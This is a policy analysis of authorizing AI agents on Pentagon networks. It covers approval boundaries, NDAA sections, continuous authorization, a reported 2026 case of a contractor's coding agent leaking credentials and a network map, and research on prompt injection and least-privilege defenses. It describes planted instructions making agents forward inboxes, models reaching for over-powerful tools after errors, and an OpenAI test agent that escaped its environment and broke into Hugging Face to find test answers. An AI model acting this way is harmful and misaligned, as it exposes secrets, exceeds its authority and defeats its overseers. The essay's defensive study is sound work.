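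Every approval also has a boundary between the parts it covers and everything else. A payroll program's boundary rarely changes, but an agent's changes whenever someone connects another tool or data source. One official might approve an agent that reads repair records, and another might approve an agent that sends email. Both decisions could be sensible, but a single agent with both abilities can email a submarine's repair dates to someone outside the Navy.

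Courtney proposes a standard "bill of materials" for AI systems. If it listed each agent's model, tools and data sources, an official could at least notice when the authorization boundary had changed.

Reciprocity makes these problems worse because it relies on the assumption that software tested in one place will behave similarly in another. Suppose the Air Force tests an agent on travel forms, and the Navy accepts the results and connects the same agent to repair records. The software and settings are identical, so there may be no difference in configuration to test. But the new data can expose the agent to prompt injection. An agent that was harmless in the travel office might obey a command that an attacker has planted in a contractor's repair report. An official should therefore test the agent on the new data before relying on another office's results, even if the software hasn't changed.

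### Congress and the standards agencies

Congress addressed some of these weaknesses in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June, to write a security policy for AI. Courtney lists prompt injection, data leaks and tampering with models among the threats the policy must cover. The department also had to report on the threats and its security measures by August 31, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

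Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to create a framework of security standards for AI that builds on its existing ones. The department must weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025)).

Section 1533 is the provision closest to an authorizing official's work. It requires a department-wide team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethics, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The law firm adds that Congress did not ask for a list of prohibited or high-risk uses, which a Biden administration framework had included. Lawfare warns that the department may put less weight on safety than the law's text suggests, although it sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

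Lawmakers are working on further measures. The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee's proposals for fiscal 2027, which included a framework for deploying models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) is a separate bill that dates from June.

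*From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks*, an article by the contractor S2i2, explains that NIST's framework for managing AI risks is separate from the security procedure behind an authority to operate. An office could therefore follow the framework carefully and still have no permission to run its agent. NIST has started to close this gap. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalog of safeguards to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, and in January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents.

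The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies have focused on data. Their joint guidance of May 2025 recommends tracking where an AI system's data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. For the pump agent, these measures would help detect a spy's changes to the stock figures, but they wouldn't stop the agent from revealing genuine repair dates.

### Blame, delay and data owners

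An authorizing official who approves an agent that later leaks secrets will probably have to explain the decision to investigators. If the official delays a good agent for six months, the consequences fall on the commander who wanted it.

Suppose the pump agent would save the fleet $1 million a month and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million leak in its first year (these figures are invented). The expected loss that year is $1 million and the savings are $12 million, so the Navy should run it. Another month of testing might lower the chance of a leak to 0.8%. That would avoid $200,000 in expected losses but cost $1 million in lost savings. The official may order the extra month anyway, because the fleet pays for the delay while the official would take the blame for a leak.

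Long delays also create a security risk, because people who can't get an approved tool may use an unapproved one, as a contractor did with an AI agent on a Pentagon network in 2026.

Hegseth's memo pushes officials toward approval, because one who holds up an agent may now have to defend the delay to the Barrier Removal Board. In the example, that pressure would improve the decision. But if the chance of a leak were 20%, the expected loss would be $20 million, and the same pressure could lead an official to approve an agent that the Navy should reject. The memo does not change how likely a leak is, so it helps only if officials have been too cautious.

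Data owners have little influence over whether an agent is authorized. If the CIA shares a report on a network where the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later runs an agent, the DIA's authorizing official accepts the risk that the agent will expose a CIA informant. The CIA steward who released the report did not sign anything and may not know that the agent exists. Directive 503 requires each agency to let stakeholders appeal and to share its approval documents with other agencies on request, but a steward can use these provisions only after learning about the agent.

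If every data owner had to sign, each would have a veto, and a widely useful agent might need hundreds of signatures. A better approach would be to let owners attach standing conditions to their data, such as a ban on any agent that can send messages outside the network. The authorizing official would have to check these conditions before connecting the agent, and an owner would have to act only if someone wanted an exception.

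### Continuous authorization

Under continuous authorization, an official approves the way an office builds, tests and monitors a system. The office can then change the system within agreed limits without a new signature. Supporters argue that a three-year approval based on one assessment is a poor guide to software that changes every week. Davies makes the related point that compliance "does not equal security". The department wants continuous monitoring to show weaknesses in real time and prefers to assume that an attacker has already compromised some of its systems.

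This argument is especially strong for agents. If each monthly model update needed a four-month review, the Navy would have to keep using an old model, perhaps one known to be vulnerable to planted instructions. With continuous authorization, the office could run several thousand automated tests on the new model overnight and switch to it the next morning. It could switch back if complaints rose.

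Stanley wants AI to speed up the paperwork too. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, the department is trying out agents that write the documents for an authority to operate. This could leave assessors more time for testing. But an official who reads a fluent document from an agent may think someone has checked a safeguard when nobody has. The agent should cite a test result for each statement, and a person should repeat some of the tests.

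The main objection to continuous authorization is that monitoring often detects harm only after it has happened. Turning off the pump agent would not recover repair dates it had already sent. Monitoring also works best on things that software can count, such as missing security updates or failed logins. An ordinary-looking summary that identifies an informant is much harder to detect.

Continuous authorization also makes it less clear who is responsible. An official who signs in January approves a process, and the model that causes a leak in October may not have existed then. The engineer who installed the model can point out that it passed every automated test. The signature loses much of its purpose if nobody decided that this particular agent was safe enough.

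Stanley's approach is to release software when it is about 80% ready, find out what breaks and fix it. This approach, like Hegseth's tolerance for imperfect alignment, suits systems that handle travel forms much better than systems that handle submarine repair records.

A sensible rule would let the office update the model under continuous authorization if the new version passed its tests and kept the same permissions. An official would have to sign again before the agent gained a new source of data, a new group of users or a new way to send information out. Those changes raise the maximum damage the agent can do, and they should happen less often than model updates.

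This division has a weakness, because a more capable model can do more harm with the same permissions. It might combine records that its predecessor could not connect, or find a flaw in the software meant to contain it. The tests for each update would have to include attempts to make the agent do both, and an official should review any large jump in the results before the new model goes into use.

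## An AI agent with its user's full access: the 2026 contractor case and the experiments

Authorizing officials can judge only the agents that someone submits to them. On October 29, 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that a contractor working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal AI agent to a Pentagon system and given the agent their own login. The contractor, rather than any senior official, seems to have decided on this access, apparently to save work.

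### What the agent reportedly did

*A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes WIRED's report, which relied on unnamed sources. Accenture rejects the allegations. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet behind heavy security.

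The contractor wanted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write code and start cloud servers. With the contractor's login, the agent had an administrator's powers and could skip the usual security checks. It wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf. The work required internet access, and while online the agent appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had already flagged the site as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

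The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026). WIRED's sources did not know whether the website had kept what it received.

WIRED found no evidence that hackers had entered classified systems. But 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, describes two ways the harm could spread. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, pointed out that unclassified records can add up to a secret, for example if one shows where hazardous material is stored and another shows the building's weak points. The harm could also spread through code, because developers test some software on NIPRNet before installing it on classified networks. An intruder with a stolen login could hide a back door in that software. Williams said the government's scanning tools look for accidental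 flaws and may miss a deliberate one.

An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations "to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. According to Bot Mutiny, Accenture would not say who had investigated, and it did not dispute that some kind of incident had taken place. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without authorization. By early December, no public information seemed to have settled whose account was right.

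Federal contractors must report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of discovering it. WIRED's sources said that Accenture did not report this one at first and that its staff had not considered it urgent. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consulting company Hunter Strategy, said an incident like this would have to be reported, but that contractors who disclose incidents can lose government work. Accenture holds nearly $605 million in Pentagon contracts. The rule therefore relies on the company with the most to lose from reporting. The 72 hours also start only at discovery, which in this case took two months.

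### Why agents get so much access

Unlike the human leakers, the contractor does not seem to have wanted any records to leave the network. Giving an agent one's own login is the easiest way to make it work. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents routinely reverse Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a program should start with no access. Once installed, such an agent can use its user's files, credentials and network connection, and it also reads text written by strangers.

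An agent is valuable because it can adapt its plan as it works. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), this tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start, so they don't have to predict which ones it will need.

Most accounts also carry more permissions than their owners use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub. When its first approach fails, an agent with its user's login may try permissions that the user mostly leaves alone.

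The contractor's agent probably needed permission to change one code repository and to start certain servers. It did not need a password that also opened everything else, and it could not have sent that password to a website if it had never had it.

### Prompt injection

WIRED did not report that anyone had attacked the contractor's agent, which may have sent the credentials out during its ordinary work. But the flaw that NIST had flagged on the website would allow prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The attack is possible because a language model receives both its user's request and the documents it retrieves as text, and does not reliably distinguish which parts are commands.

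*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the problem is hard. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, which are to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary in a work chat. One of those messages is from an attacker, who asks the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent is misled, it forwards the inbox and then posts the summary, so the user sees a finished task and suspects nothing.

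Telling the agent to ignore all instructions in emails would not help, because the colleague's legitimate request was also in an email. The agent has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow.

Attack success rates vary widely with the model and the test. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, each paired with five planted instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent decided each step as it went along, and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complex instructions. Shi and colleagues ran a different test, in which attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defense succeeded only 6.8% of the time.

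Better training can make these attacks less likely to succeed, while narrower permissions limit what a successful attacker gains.

### Narrowing what an agent may do

Many experiments on permissions use AgentDojo, a simulated office in which agents handle email, files, work chat, banking, and travel. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 tasks and 629 security tests. Researchers measure how often an agent completes its user's task and how often it carries out an attacker's.

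Progent, which Shi and colleagues built, sits between an agent and its tools. A language model first reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted actions. In the email example, the first list would allow only a search for the colleague's email. After the agent finds it, the model proposes adding permission to read recent messages and post in the chat. Once the agent finds the user's name in the chat, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. The list never includes sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt to forward the inbox.

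A language model writes the lists, so an attacker might mislead that model too. An ordinary program therefore compares each new list with the old one. It accepts a list that only removes permissions, but if a list adds any, a person must approve it or a rule set in advance must allow it.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Task success stayed about the same on both. The setup deliberately approved every request for more permissions. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

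A cruder defense tested on AgentDojo limited the agent to a set of tools chosen before it started. It blocked fewer attacks than Progent and reduced task success more, because it could not allow emails to one person while forbidding emails to another.

Other results confirm that the design of the restrictions matters more than their strictness. *Ajar* (2026) reports a test of five defenses on AgentDojo that measured how much unnecessary permission each one left open. Two left almost the same amount, but their task completion rates differed by 37 percentage points. An agency that adopted the worse of the two might wrongly conclude that least privilege itself makes agents useless.

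These figures have limits. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only the agent's use of tools, so an attacker could still make the agent give its user false advice. For example, a planted sentence that lowered the Navy's forecast of pump parts would pass all of Progent's checks. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), some of AgentDojo's attacks also overwrite information that the agent needs for its task. The agent could not complete those tasks under any defense, so the scores overstate how much defenses reduce its usefulness.

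### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent can also use more access than it needs when nobody is attacking it. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this on eleven models in 544 scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent that had to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database, skipping the usual checks.

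Six of the eleven models chose a more powerful tool too early in over 30% of scenarios. This was much more common after ordinary tools failed. Those tools returned a temporary error on first use, as real software often does. GPT-5.2 started with an overly powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from choosing overly powerful tools. After such training, one small model refused far more harmful requests but chose overly powerful tools in 60.7% of scenarios, up from 50.4%. The training had taught it to recognize harmful requests, but the requests in these scenarios were harmless.

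In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested a simpler approach on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They labeled each tool with how much power it had. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools, because the agent tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. The labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but its overall completion rate fell from 96.0% to 90.4%.

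Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different weakness. Without labels or instructions, it used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed the task in just 19.9% of all scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, although a second try would have worked. A manager who saw only the completion rate might give this agent more access when it only needed to retry the ordinary tools. The instruction alone raised its completion rate to 32.0% and lowered its use of powerful tools.

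More specific training seems to work better still. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to stay within the authority each task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share in which it exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, or about 79 in every 10,000. Tu and Tu still recommend keeping permission checks outside the model.

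The models in these tests are older or smaller than the best ones available in December 2026, so the exact rates will have changed. The experiments still show that some failures that seem to come from a lack of access have other causes.

### How much an agent should read

Progent's results are limited evidence for need to know. In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely and focused on restricting its actions. The results suggest that an agency can sharply limit what an agent does without making it less useful. They provide little evidence about limiting which records the agent may read, which is where need to know and need to share differ.

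No public experiment seems to vary how much data an agent may read and measure both how well it does ordinary tasks and how often attacks succeed. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* came closest among the studies of compilation, but it tested an adversary who questioned several agents, not one who planted instructions. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving the same agent 10, 100 and then 1,000 folders, with the same tasks and planted attacks each time, and counting the completed tasks and leaked secrets.

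Without such a test, people who want agents to see almost everything are relying on a reasonable guess. Access to more records must help when the answer is in one the agent could not otherwise open. It may not help with a task like the contractor's, where most of the necessary files are known in advance. It could hurt if the agent has to pick the right file from thousands of similar ones.

Reading and acting are also harder to separate than Progent's design suggests, because files can contain passwords. An agent allowed to read every file on a server but not change any could find an administrator's password in an old file and log in with it. An agency therefore has to remove stored credentials before it gives an agent broad read access.

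An agent can sometimes use data without reading it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a way to hide part of a research program from Claude Code while still letting the compiler, which turns code into a working program, read it. The Navy could do something similar with its pump records. The agent would send a question to a fixed program, which would read the repair dates and return only the number of parts the fleet is likely to need. This works for questions someone has foreseen, but much less well for an analyst looking for an unexpected connection.

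### A break-even sum

The following example, with invented figures, shows what an agency would need to know to decide whether wide access is worthwhile. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks a year, and wider access raises its success rate by 10 percentage points. The agent would complete 100 more tasks a year. If each is worth one unit, the benefit is 100 units a year.

Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year that someone takes control of the agent, whichever access it has. With wider access, that person can do more damage. The expected extra loss is 0.02 times the added damage, so wider access pays only if

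0.02 × added damage < 100, or added damage < 5,000 units.

If a compromise would cause 3,000 more units of loss with wide access than with narrow access, the expected extra loss is 60 units. That is less than the benefit of 100, so the agency should grant wide access. If the difference would be 20,000 units, the expected extra loss is 400 and the agency should refuse.

This version assumes that access affects only the damage from a compromise, but more access can also make a compromise more likely, because the agent reads more text that an attacker could have written. If each source independently has a 0.1% chance per year of containing a planted instruction that works, an agent's yearly chance of compromise is about 2% with 20 sources, about 5% with 50, and almost 10% with 100.

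Suppose that a compromise with narrow access would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that the expected loss is 20 units a year. Wide access is then worthwhile only if its expected loss is below 120 units a year.

| Yearly chance of compromise with wide access | Highest cost of a compromise at which wide access breaks even | Added damage compared with narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,000 | 5,000 |
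| 3% | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 200 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 0 |

If wide access raises the chance of a compromise from 2% to 5%, the agency can tolerate almost three-quarters less added damage. Above 12%, wide access is the worse choice even if a compromise would do no more damage than before.

The AgentDojo results suggest that the chance can rise by far more than this when an agent has no limits on what it can do. If an attacker makes two serious, independent attempts a year, the yearly chance of compromise is about 2% at the 1.0% attack success rate measured with Progent, and about 64% (1 − 0.601²) at the undefended agent's 39.9%. With damage still at 1,000 units, the expected loss rises from 20 to about 640, far more than the 100 units the extra tasks are worth. Real attackers may do better or worse than the benchmark's, but the difference is so large that the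 conclusion would hold even if these rates were well off. A persistent attacker is still dangerous with Progent in place, since ten attempts a year would give about a 10% chance of success.

The estimate of the benefit may also be badly wrong. The calculation counts all completed tasks equally, which is fair for routine coding but not for intelligence work. Suppose wide read access would let an agent prevent one disaster in ten years, as matching Nawaf al Hazmi's name to his visa file might have done in 2000. If preventing that disaster were worth 10,000 units, the benefit would rise by 1,000 units a year. With the chance of compromise still at 2%, the agency could then accept up to 55,000 units of added damage from a compromise.

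Weighing benefit against possible damage can therefore justify wide access at a counterterrorism center and narrow access for a contractor who writes code. In the contractor's case, the benefit was some time saved for the person who made the choice, who bore little of the risk. The possible damage included a stranger getting an administrator's login to a system that several intelligence agencies share.

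### Access for one task at a time

An agency can give an agent the access each task needs and take it back afterwards. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding tool that sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any of the project's files. Text planted in those files therefore cannot influence the limit. If the agent passes part of its work to other agents, it can give them only permissions within that limit.

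Withdrawing the access afterwards is easy to neglect. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each action from maintaining least privilege for as long as the agent is in use. Suppose the Navy lets an agent read repair records on Monday to make a forecast. If nobody removes the permission, the agent can read them again on Friday for an unrelated task, and a program that checks each action individually will find nothing wrong.

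Temporary credentials expire without anyone having to revoke them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent never holds a lasting password. If the contractor's agent had worked this way, the website would have received a credential that soon stopped working. The network map would still have leaked, and the credential's expiry would not have made the map less useful. To prevent that leak, the agency would also have had to restrict which websites the agent could contact.

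The best-measured drawback of this approach is the number of approvals it requires. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of changes to the permission list added permissions and so needed approval. At that rate, if an office's agents made 1,000 changes a day, someone would have to review 60 requests, which would take two hours at two minutes each. That is much more manageable than approving every action.

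The office could also handle these requests automatically. Refusing them all was the most secure automatic setting, but some tasks need permissions that nobody could have predicted from the user's request. Even when all of them were approved, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded, so starting with a short list seems to provide most of the protection. Having a person review the first list and every addition reduced the rate to zero. But that test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address, and a tired official may not notice one.

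Other drawbacks remain largely unmeasured. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the field has no agreed criteria for judging these systems, and recommends that researchers report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Most of the available tests also use simulated offices, whereas the contractor's agent worked in a software repository. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that nobody has properly tested such defenses in repositories, where the documentation is full of commands that an agent legitimately has to follow.

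The smallest sufficient permission can also be unclear. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two permissions may each be just enough for a task even though neither contains the other. For example, to find when a submarine's pump last failed, an agent could read either that submarine's complete file or the pump records of the whole fleet. Software can list both options, but someone who understands the danger of revealing each set of records has to choose.

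### Limits that an agent or its user can get around

All these methods rely on limits that the agent cannot remove. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Nextgov/FCW that agencies should use separate technical controls to stop an agent from reaching systems or changing data outside its permissions, rather than rely on telling it what not to do (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026).

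Even per-task access limits can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an agent could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced some of the agent's safeguards. The agent found an unknown flaw in its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. On the way it obtained credentials that nobody had meant to give it, so a list of its per-task permissions would have been correct at the start but wrong a few days later. An agency therefore also has to watch for logins from places where its agents should not be.

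In the experiments, the person running the agent wants the restrictions to work. The contractor, however, reportedly used a personal account and handed over a password, so a permission system in the Pentagon's own AI tools would not have applied. Contractors often have access to both government and commercial systems, and Leslie Nielsen of the security company Mimecast told Nextgov/FCW that a way into one could eventually lead to the other.

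The Pentagon can make a shared password less useful by requiring a physical card and a person's presence for administrative logins, and by blocking connections to unapproved AI services. But these controls alone would leave contractors under the same pressure to deliver code quickly and cheaply. Offering them an approved coding agent, with temporary credentials for each job, would require the Pentagon to do some of the approval work measured above. It would also give the contractor most of the convenience they reportedly wanted, and the system's owners would know from the first day that an agent was on it.
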